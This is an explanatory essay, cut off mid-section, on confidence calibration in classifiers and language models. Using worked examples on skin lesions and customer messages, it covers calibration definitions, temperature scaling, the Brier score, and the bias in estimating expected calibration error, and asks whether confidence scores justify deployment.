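# Confidence calibration and selective prediction in classifiers, and whether confidence scores justify deployment

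## Classifiers, confidence scores and the case for deployment

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, or customers' messages into the departments that should handle them. Many classifiers also give each answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as the probability that the answer is right. Researchers who work on confidence calibration study whether that reading is correct, for example whether about 90% of the answers with confidence 0.9 are right. In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence is high and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or another system.

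A model's accuracy does not show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which has confidence scores that track its correctness. Users can spot that model's errors by their low scores, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers. They also checked the public reports for nine releases of large language models (systems that generate text), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration figures in none.

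People act on confidence scores. For example, a radiologist who sees 90% confidence on a malignant lesion may follow up less closely, and a content moderator may take irreversible action on a toxicity score of 99%. Both examples come from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which treats the score as an implicit claim about reliability.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) announced Jev, a model that chooses among options defined by the caller and gives each a probability. Almeida, who founded the company behind Jev, argues that a model with 95% accuracy cannot automate a task unless it also signals which cases fall in the other 5%. Calibrated confidence is meant to provide that signal. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, reports that Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI have since released products of the same kind. Saha also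 noticed people using the default cut-off of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

A label is the category that an input belongs to, and a labelled case is an input together with its correct label. Given a new input, a typical classifier first computes one raw score, or logit, for each possible label. Raw scores can be any size and can be negative, so nobody can read them as probabilities. A formula called softmax converts them. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the total:

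$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here *z* stands for the raw scores, *K* is the number of labels, and *p*ₖ is the number that label *k* ends up with. Exponentials are always positive and the division makes the results sum to one, so the output has the form of a probability distribution. Take a customer's message and three departments:

| Department | Raw score | Exponential | Softmax | Softmax with raw scores halved |
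|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
| Technical support | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 | 0.164 |
| Sales | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

The classifier outputs the label with the highest raw score, and its confidence is usually that label's softmax value (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Here the output would be "billing, 0.94".

The last column shows how little softmax guarantees. Halving every raw score leaves the answer unchanged and the total still comes to one, but the confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.74. If the classifier's scores all shrank in this way, its accuracy would not move at all. At most one of the two figures can match how often answers like this one are right, and it takes labelled cases to find out which. (Some products compute their confidence figure by a different formula, which is one more reason to check.)

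Brom and Weigang (2026) argue in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that a confidence score, such as the 0.97 in the model output "billing, 0.97", justifies a statement about groups of decisions but not about any single decision. They observe that software tends to treat the score as a guarantee.

### Where the labelled cases come from

Labels are expensive because somebody has to read the message or examine the lesion. Developers use some labelled cases as training data, from which an algorithm builds the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They hold back a separate set, called the calibration sample, and use it after the classifier is built to measure confidence, adjust it or choose a threshold.

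The cases have to be separate because a classifier's confidence on its own training data is a poor guide. Guo and colleagues describe the mechanism in neural networks. Training reduces a penalty that depends on confidence as well as on right and wrong. Once the network gets nearly all the training cases right, the algorithm keeps reducing the penalty by raising the network's confidence.

A second distinction is between the source domain, the population from which the labelled cases came, and the deployment domain, the population of cases the classifier will be used on. The two are sometimes nearly identical, as when a company labels a random sample of this week's messages and runs the classifier on next week's, but they often differ. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of magnetic resonance imaging,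 where a local hospital may acquire its scans differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data and may have no expert annotations of its own. They assume two labelled sets from the source domain, one for training and one for validation, and only images from the deployment domain. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers the same situation and points out that traditional calibration methods need labels, which the new domain lacks.

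The gap is easy to miss when the classifier comes from a vendor. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) imagines two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same message and prompt, so its scores might match the actual frequency of spam at only one of them. The vendor's tests on its own data would not show which one.

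### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on a calibration sample of 200 cases from the source domain. The results fall into two groups.

| Group | Cases | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 120 | 0.98 | 118 | 98.3% |
| Lower confidence | 80 | 0.86 | 70 | 87.5% |
| All | 200 | 0.932 | 188 | 94.0% |

The developer now wants to use the classifier in a domain with no labels. For example, the labelled photographs of skin lesions might come from one hospital, and the new ones from a second hospital where no dermatologist has labelled anything. Real classifiers spread their confidence over many values, but we use two groups to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose also that every score in the first group is higher than every score in the second, so that a single threshold, such as 0.95, separates them.

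These results look good. In each group the mean confidence is within two percentage points of the accuracy, and 10 of the 12 errors are in the smaller group, where confidence is lower.

The match between confidence and accuracy also looks especially valuable for the second hospital because it would let the developer predict accuracy there without labels. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of an image classifier whose confidence is 0.6 on half the images and 0.4 on the other half. If the classifier is calibrated, it will be right on 60% of the first half and 40% of the second, so its overall accuracy will be 50%. A developer could decide from this estimate, without looking at any labels, that the classifier is not good enough to deploy. Similarly, if the second hospital's images fell evenly into the two groups, with the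 same mean confidence in each, overall mean confidence would be 0.92, and the developer would predict an accuracy of 92% before any dermatologist had seen an image.

### Five premises

The case for deployment that developers build from figures like these is seldom written out in full. It needs at least five premises:

1. In the source domain, the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. The calibration sample is large enough to show this.
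3. A confidence threshold picks out answers that are accurate enough.
4. Cases in the deployment domain behave like the cases in the sample.
5. That accuracy suffices, given what errors cost.

The conclusion is that the developer may deploy the classifier and let it act alone on answers above the threshold. In the premise about the threshold, "accurate enough" means that these answers meet an accuracy target the developer has set, such as 98%. Whether that target is sensible depends on costs, so a separate premise covers them.

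Businesses already use something close to this reasoning. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, describes a large insurer that used a Microsoft service to extract values from forms. The insurer used confidence scores, together with links to the passage supporting each value, to decide which values most needed a person's attention. The human review workload fell by nearly half compared with earlier systems. Filcik attributes this to calibrating the scores against real, representative documents, rather than to any single threshold. Calibration of this kind depends on the documents being representative, that is, on deployment cases behaving like the sample.

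What happens to the conclusion if one premise goes and the other four stay?

If confidence does not match accuracy, the developer can no longer read 0.98 as 98% accuracy, or average the scores at the second hospital to predict accuracy there. In another example from ICLR Blogposts, a classifier has confidence 0.9 on half its cases, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 on the rest, where it is right 20% of the time. Its average confidence is 80%, but its accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.8 would still select the better half, and anyone with labels could find its 80% accuracy by counting the right answers. Likewise, the count of 118 right out of 120 would stand even if the scores in that group had averaged 0.7. So a developer who has labels can do without the premise that confidence matches accuracy to some extent, while one who has no labels relies on it heavily.

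The premise about sample size is needed to generalize from the 200 cases to the population they came from. Without it, the table accurately describes 200 answers but supports no conclusion about the next 200, even from the same hospital. In a sample this small, one more error among the 120 would lower accuracy in that group to 97.5% and make the classifier look slightly overconfident instead of slightly underconfident.

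Without a threshold that works, the developer must accept either all the classifier's answers or none. This can happen even when confidence matches accuracy perfectly. If the classifier had given all 200 cases a confidence of 0.94 and got the same 188 right, the match would be exact, and so better than in the table, but no threshold could separate the 12 errors from the correct answers. The case for deployment would then depend on the overall accuracy of 94%, which would be too low for a developer with a target of 98%.

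If deployment cases do not behave like the sample, what the developer has learned about the source domain remains true, but it no longer supports a conclusion about the second hospital. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume, for the calibration methods they test, that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Brom and Weigang set a similar condition for any rule meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the cases a model decides alone, which is that someone has checked the rule on data like those it will handle. At the second hospital the classifier might again put 60% of images above the threshold, with a mean confidence of 0.98, but be right on only 90% of them. The developer would see the same scores as before. More labelled cases from the first hospital would not rule this out, even though they would strengthen the premise about sample size.

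The remaining premise concerns how much harm the errors do. If the other four premises hold and the second hospital sends 10,000 images in the same proportions as the sample, about 6,000 will be above the threshold, and at the sample's rate of 2 errors in 120 the classifier will get 100 of them wrong. The other 4,000 go to dermatologists. With no threshold, the classifier would get 600 of the 10,000 wrong. To decide whether to use it, the hospital needs to consider how serious the errors are as well as how many to expect. If the inputs were customers' messages, most companies would probably accept 100 misdirected ones in 6,000 to avoid reading the rest. A hundred mistakes about skin lesions could be more serious, depending on which mistakes they are. Li and colleagues warn that accuracy can approach 100% on lopsided data even when a classifier puts every case in the majority class. If 12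 of the 200 lesions in the sample were malignant, a program that called every lesion benign would get 188 right, the same number as the classifier in the example, but would miss every cancer.

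## What calibration says about a prediction

The case for deployment starts from the premise that a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy in the source domain. To state this exactly, let *Y* be the correct label of a case, *Ŷ* the classifier's answer and *C* its confidence in that answer. The classifier is calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every value of } c$$

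The vertical bar means "among cases where", so among cases with confidence 0.8, accuracy should be 80%. The probability refers to a whole population. Guo and colleagues note that nobody can compute it exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and few cases share the same value. In practice, people group cases with similar confidence, as in the table of 200 cases.

### One label, all labels and groups

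This definition pools all answers with the same confidence, whichever label they name. That can hide a lot, as Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show with an imaginary classifier. It diagnoses one disease in half of all patients and a second disease in the rest, always with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second always. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the classifier meets the definition, although 0.6 is badly wrong for every patient. Gupta and Ramdas propose a stricter condition, which has to hold separately for each answer *k*:

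$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c,\ \hat{Y} = k) = c$$

They call this top-label calibration, where the top label is the one with the highest score. Brom and Weigang, among others, use the same name for the looser condition, which Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) call confidence calibration in *Classifier Calibration*. Below, "calibration" on its own means the looser condition.

The difference matters in real networks too. Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on small photographs in ten categories. Its answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 looked well calibrated because their accuracy was close to their mean confidence of 0.545. But in this range the network was right about 20% of the time when it named one category and about 90% of the time when it named another.

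Both conditions ignore the probabilities of the labels that the classifier did not choose. These can be important: a dermatologist may want to see every lesion with a 10% chance of being malignant, even though the classifier's answer for such a lesion is "benign". Class-wise calibration covers this use. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *k*, then

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = s) = s \quad \text{for every label } k \text{ and every value } s$$

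so 10% of the lesions with a malignancy probability of 0.10 should be malignant. Stricter still is calibration of the whole probability vector, which requires

$$P(Y = k \mid p = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every label } k \text{ and every vector } q$$

If a classifier is fully calibrated, then among the customer messages it scores as 0.7 billing, 0.2 technical support and 0.1 sales, the true labels occur in exactly those proportions. Many people assume this is what "calibrated" means. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019), which named the weaker property "confidence calibration", notes that authors do not always recognize the difference. However, Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five labels, because so few cases have the same set of scores.

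None of these definitions looks at the input itself. Suppose that the 80 lower-confidence cases in the example with 200 cases came from two kinds of camera, half from phones and half from dermatoscopes (magnifying instruments for examining skin):

| Photographs | Cases | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 40 | 0.86 | 31 | 77.5% |
| Dermatoscope | 40 | 0.86 | 39 | 97.5% |
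| Both | 80 | 0.86 | 70 | 87.5% |

The classifier is overconfident by 8.5 percentage points on phone photographs and underconfident by 11.5 on the others. These errors nearly cancel, so the combined row looks well calibrated. If the second hospital takes all its photographs by phone and the rates in the sample hold, accuracy at this confidence will be only 77.5% there. The different mix of photographs would be enough to cause this drop, even if the classifier handled phone photographs the same way as before.

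Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, a condition that rules out such cancelling. They were concerned with discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated over the community, but members who were well able to repay would be refused along with the rest. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a specified collection. For confidence scores, with *A* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *X* the input, the condition is

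$$\left|\,E[A - C \mid X \in G,\ C = c]\,\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ and every value } c$$

where *E* is an average and *α* is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap. They cannot include every possible subset of the population, because that would amount to demanding perfect predictions, which no small sample could support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the collection to fairly large groups that a simple computation, such as a small decision tree, can pick out from the data. They prove that an algorithm can adjust any existing predictor to satisfy the condition without making it less accurate.

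Miscalibration is harder to detect when nobody knows which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, present a method that looks for these groups automatically. It learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between correctness and confidence in each neighbourhood. They applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks and compared two regions it found, one overconfident and one underconfident. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test cases on average.

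### What follows for a single case

Silva Filho and colleagues quote an old explanation from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, of what an 80% chance of rain means. Over the long run, it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast, so one dry day does not make the forecast wrong. Similarly, a classifier's result on one lesion can neither confirm nor refute a confidence of 0.86.

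This also holds at the top of the scale. The company behind Jev says that outcomes with probability 1.0 should occur 100% of the time, and that such rates describe groups of predictions. Brom and Weigang checked this on requests in Portuguese, where Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00 and got 724 right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards, and an accuracy of 99.45% is compatible with calibration on that reading. But the four wrong answers had the same score as the 724 right ones.

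Every case also belongs to many groups, and the classifier's accuracy can differ between them. Suppose it calls a phone photograph benign with confidence 0.86. Among all the lower-confidence cases in the sample, the classifier is right 87.5% of the time, and among phone photographs 77.5%. The figure may be lower or higher for phone photographs of elderly patients. Narrower groups are more relevant to the patient, but they contain fewer labelled cases, and a group that matched the patient in every detail would contain only that patient. A hospital that applies one rule to thousands of images can plan with the 87.5% figure, but an individual patient has less reason to accept it.

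### Accuracy and ranking

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. Similarly, the earlier variant of the skin-lesion classifier reports confidence 0.94 on all 200 cases, so its scores can't show which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Calibration also doesn't imply accuracy. A program that picks between two equally common labels by coin toss and always reports confidence 0.5 is calibrated but wrong half the time.

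A classifier can also lose its calibration while its accuracy and its ranking of cases stay the same. For example, a software bug might halve every confidence score, so that 0.98 becomes 0.49 and 0.86 becomes 0.43. The scores would then understate how often the classifier's answers are correct.

The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, as the threshold falls, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

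$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

Here *C*⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and *C*⁻ is that of the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The 200 cases give 188 × 12 = 2,256 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If all cases in a group are treated as having the same confidence, the right answer has the higher confidence in 118 × 10 = 1,180 pairs, and 936 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,180 + 468) / 2,256, or 0.73. Halving the scores leaves it at 0.73. Giving every case a confidence of 0.94 lowers it to 0.5.

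Brom and Weigang compared Jev with Laya, a family of models with the same purpose and public weights. On requests in English, Jev had an AUROC of 0.89 and one version of Laya had 0.88, so the two separated right from wrong answers about equally well. But Jev's expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.019, while that of the Laya version was 0.232.

### The Brier score and log loss

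Some measures reward calibration and ranking together. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - A_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,\,y_i}$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Brier's original version adds up squared differences over all the labels, so it runs from 0 to 2. In practice, the two scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. With two labels, a wrong answer at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum but 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and a wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the log loss infinite.

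Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of being right is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For log loss with two outcomes, the expected score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is also lowest at *p* = *q*. The mean absolute difference looks reasonable but lacks this property. Someone who knows that the probability is 0.8 expects a score of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and a lower, better score of 0.20 for reporting 1.

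Developers train many classifiers with log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Brom and Weigang argue that the confidence of these classifiers still needs checking, because properness is a property of the training objective and guarantees nothing about the trained model on new data.

The Brier score also splits into three parts. Put cases with the same confidence into groups, and let *w* be a group's share of all cases, *c* its confidence and *a* its accuracy, with *ā* the accuracy overall. Then

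$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (a_g - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the 200 cases, reliability is 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.983)² + 0.4 × (0.86 − 0.875)², or about 0.0001. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.983 − 0.94)² + 0.4 × (0.875 − 0.94)², or about 0.0028, and uncertainty is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564.

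| Confidence scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 0.0564 | 0.0537 | 0.73 |
| 0.94 for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 | 0.50 |
| All halved | 0.2252 | 0.0028 | 0.0564 | 0.2788 | 0.73 |

The first row is less impressive than the original results suggested. The classifier's scores improve on a constant 0.94 by only about 5%, because the two groups have similar accuracy. The errors on phone and dermatoscope photographs cancel, so they lower resolution without affecting reliability. A classifier that gave these two kinds of photograph their correct confidences, 0.775 and 0.975, would raise resolution from 0.0028 to 0.0068.

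Silva Filho and colleagues use a two-part version of the split, which treats uncertainty minus resolution as a single "refinement loss". They point out that mapping each score to its observed frequency can remove the reliability term. This would gain almost nothing in the example, but it would recover nearly everything for the halved scores.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence with one number, the temperature *T*. It works as follows:

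1. Train the classifier and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on the calibration sample and keep the raw scores *z* for every case.
3. Divide all the raw scores by *T*, apply softmax and compute the log loss.
4. Find the value of *T* that makes the log loss smallest.
5. Divide the raw scores of every new case by that *T* before applying softmax.

The function to minimize is

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,\,y_i}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{ij}/T}}$$

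Consider a classifier with two labels whose winning raw score always exceeds the other by 4. Softmax gives a confidence of 0.98. If only 90% of the answers in the calibration sample are right, the log loss is smallest when the confidence is 0.90, which requires *T* = 4 / ln 9, or about 1.82. The log loss falls from 0.418 to 0.325. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. (Halving the raw scores, as in the table of customers' messages, is the same as setting *T* to 2.)

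Dividing the raw scores by any other temperature, like halving them, leaves the classifier's answers and accuracy unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the raw scores has this property. With only two labels, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, so a rule that abstains on the least confident tenth will still abstain on the same cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes this point about image analysis.

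Finding the best *T* is usually easy. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, and that it has a single minimum if the calibration sample contains at least one wrong answer. With no wrong answers, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the procedure would push every confidence score to 1. This is a risk in small samples, since a classifier with a true accuracy of 98.3% will make no errors on 30 random cases about 60% of the time. One simple remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

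Guo and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, along with the finding that modern neural networks were overconfident. Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs with 100 possible labels. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits 10,100 parameters when there are 100 labels, raised the ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to overfitting, because a correction with so many parameters fits chance patterns in the calibration sample.

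They also found that calibration tended to get worse as networks became deeper and wider, though they did not claim to have shown why. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, got worse.

Some recent models are underconfident, so a developer today can't assume that a classifier's confidence is too high. In the English results for Laya above, for example, the best temperature was 0.40, which raised the model's confidence and cut its ECE from 0.232 to 0.022. Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical results in which calibration does not simply worsen as models grow. They also trace temperature scaling back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

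### What one temperature cannot repair

A correction that uses confidence alone can only fix an error that is similar across groups. In the example, phone and dermatoscope photographs both have confidence 0.86, so any such correction changes both scores by the same amount. Lowering the score to 0.775 to correct it for phone photographs would make the underconfidence on dermatoscope photographs worse.

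Experiments from 2026 show the same problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested three classifiers of toxic comments, and the best temperature for each was 1.0, which changes nothing. One of them had an overall ECE of 0.013, yet its calibration still differed between identity subgroups. In Brom and Weigang's tests in Portuguese, temperature scaling reduced the overall ECE of another version of Laya from 0.110 to 0.045, but the ECE on requests about dates and times was still 0.312. Part of that difference arises because ECE tends to be overestimated in small groups, though Brom and Weigang do not think this explains most of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that temperature scaling improved calibration across all the data, but often worsened it on the cases where it had been good.

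Temperature scaling also cannot change a probability of zero. Jev puts exactly 1.00 on one option, after rounding, in about three quarters of its answers, which leaves every other option at zero. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the standard procedure also fits *T* to a single "correct" label per case, which is a problem when human labellers disagree.

More flexible corrections can help with some of this. *probly* (2026), a guide to a software library, explains that vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and offset, so it can repair errors that differ between labels. But it still takes only the raw scores as input, and it can do worse than a single temperature on unfamiliar cases. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data, as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is shown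 others. The labels were the same, and the temperature was fitted on held-out images of the familiar subtypes. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 2.5% to 1.4% on the familiar subtypes, but only from 21.7% to 17.8% on the unfamiliar ones. The best result on any dataset was a fall from 19.3% to 8.3%. Vector scaling did best on the familiar subtypes and worst on the unfamiliar ones. On one dataset, it left an ECE of 25.3% on the unfamiliar subtypes, compared with 19.6% for a single temperature.

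## Measuring calibration error on a small sample

The case for deployment also needs a calibration sample large enough to show that confidence matches accuracy. The developer in the example has 200 labelled cases, and in both groups the two nearly agree. Researchers usually sum up such a comparison in the expected calibration error (ECE), which for a whole population is

$$\text{ECE} = E\,\Bigl|\,P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C) - C\,\Bigr|$$

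That is the true calibration error, and a sample can only estimate it. The standard estimate sorts the *n* cases into *M* bins by confidence and compares the averages in each bin:

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of cases in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that the classifier got right, and conf is their mean confidence. With the example's two groups as bins, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.983 − 0.98| + 0.4 × |0.875 − 0.86|, or 0.002 + 0.006 = 0.008. That looks excellent compared with the 110-layer ResNet described earlier, which still had an ECE of 0.013 after temperature scaling.

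A common variant averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. In the example it is 0.010, the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score. Several results below use this version.

### How the choice of bins changes the answer

Suppose that the 80 lower-confidence scores actually run from 0.78 to 0.94, and the developer splits that group in half:

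| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.94 | 120 | 0.98 | 118 | 98.3% | 0.003 |
| 0.86 to 0.94 | 40 | 0.90 | 34 | 85.0% | 0.050 |
| 0.78 to 0.86 | 40 | 0.82 | 36 | 90.0% | 0.080 |

The ECE is now 0.028, more than three times as high, although the classifier and the data are the same. The classifier may be overconfident around 0.90 and underconfident around 0.82, in which case the errors cancelled out in the wider bin. Or it may be calibrated, and the errors may be due to chance. At these confidences a calibrated classifier would get about 36 and 33 answers right on average, so the difference is two answers in one bin and three in the other.

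Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the bins. Many follow Guo and colleagues and use 15 bins of equal width. Others use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases. In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) set the number of bins to the square root of the sample size, which gives 14 bins for 200 cases.

The choice of calibration estimate can affect decisions. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, compared three ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers. For three of the ten, the best method under the standard ECE differed from the best under their own estimate. They also found that equal-mass bins gave consistently more accurate estimates than equal-width bins. Modern classifiers give most of their answers very high confidence, so equal-width bins put nearly all the cases in the top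 bin and leave the others almost empty.

### Why the estimate is usually too high

A classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time at confidence 0.90 will get 36 of 40 such cases right on average, but 34 or 38 would be unremarkable. Either result gives a gap of 0.05 between accuracy and confidence, and because the formula takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Over many samples, the average gap in this bin is 0.037, even though the true gap is zero.

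The same calculation for the whole example gives the ECE that chance alone would produce. The last column assumes a perfectly calibrated classifier with the three confidence levels in the table above.

| Bins | ECE in the sample | Average ECE under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 200 (one case each) | 0.114 | 0.119 |

The developer's 0.008 is less than half of what a perfectly calibrated classifier would average on a sample this size. It can't show that the true calibration error is below 0.01, since even a classifier with no calibration error would usually have a higher measured error. The 0.028 from three bins isn't much evidence of miscalibration either. With one case per bin, the formula compares each confidence score with 0 or 1, so the result has little to do with calibration.

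For *M* equal-mass bins and an accuracy of about *a* in each, the average contribution of chance is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows some calibration error on a finite sample, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 15 bins and 94% accuracy, this error averages about 0.05 for 200 cases and 0.01 for 5,000. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

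Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulation. They drew 200 confidence scores from a distribution fitted to those of a real image classifier, then marked each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, so the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. They calculated ECE with 15 equal-width bins and repeated the procedure a million times. The estimates were systematically well above zero.

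In further simulations, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and generally shrank as the true error grew, because when a bin has a large real gap, chance widens it in some samples and narrows it in others, and the two effects roughly cancel. Since the bias depends on the true error, a single reading is hard to correct. With 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were distributed.

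Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, show the effect of sample size on real data. They took 771 sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender bias, and measured the confidence of a language model, DeepSeek-8B, in its choice between a male and a female pronoun. An answer counted as right if it matched the judgement of human annotators. They then drew 100 random subsets of each size and computed the ECE of each:

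| Cases in subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean falls by only 0.023. This fits the simulations, because the model is badly miscalibrated and its real gaps are larger than those due to chance. The spread is a bigger problem for anyone with a single small sample. The standard deviation for 500 cases is also too low, because two subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences share most of their cases and so differ less than two fresh samples would. The usual correction raises it from 0.008 to about 0.013.

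### How bins can hide error

Binning can also make the estimate too low. Opposite errors in the same bin cancel, like those on phone and dermatoscope photographs. In the example, merging two bins with gaps of 0.08 and 0.05 in opposite directions produced a gap of 0.015. If those gaps were real, the two-bin estimate of 0.008 would leave out most of the error.

As the sample grows, the chance gaps that inflate ECE disappear, but the cancellation within bins that lowers it remains. With fixed bins and unlimited data, the estimate therefore either equals the true error or falls below it. A small-sample ECE can be too high or too low overall, depending on which effect is larger, and the developer does not know which is.

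In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial case in which accuracy swings above and below confidence many times along the confidence scale. Tests with a fixed number of bins could not detect swings narrower than a bin, even with larger samples. More bins would reveal narrower swings but also increase chance error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample and also depends on the classifier, so no fixed number, such as 15, is right in general.

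### Why estimation needs assumptions

Lee and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without assuming something about how accuracy varies with confidence. In a simplified version of their argument, we cut the confidence scale into extremely narrow strips and toss a coin for each one. Accuracy in a strip is 0.1 above confidence if the coin lands heads and 0.1 below if it lands tails, so the classifier's calibration error is 0.1.

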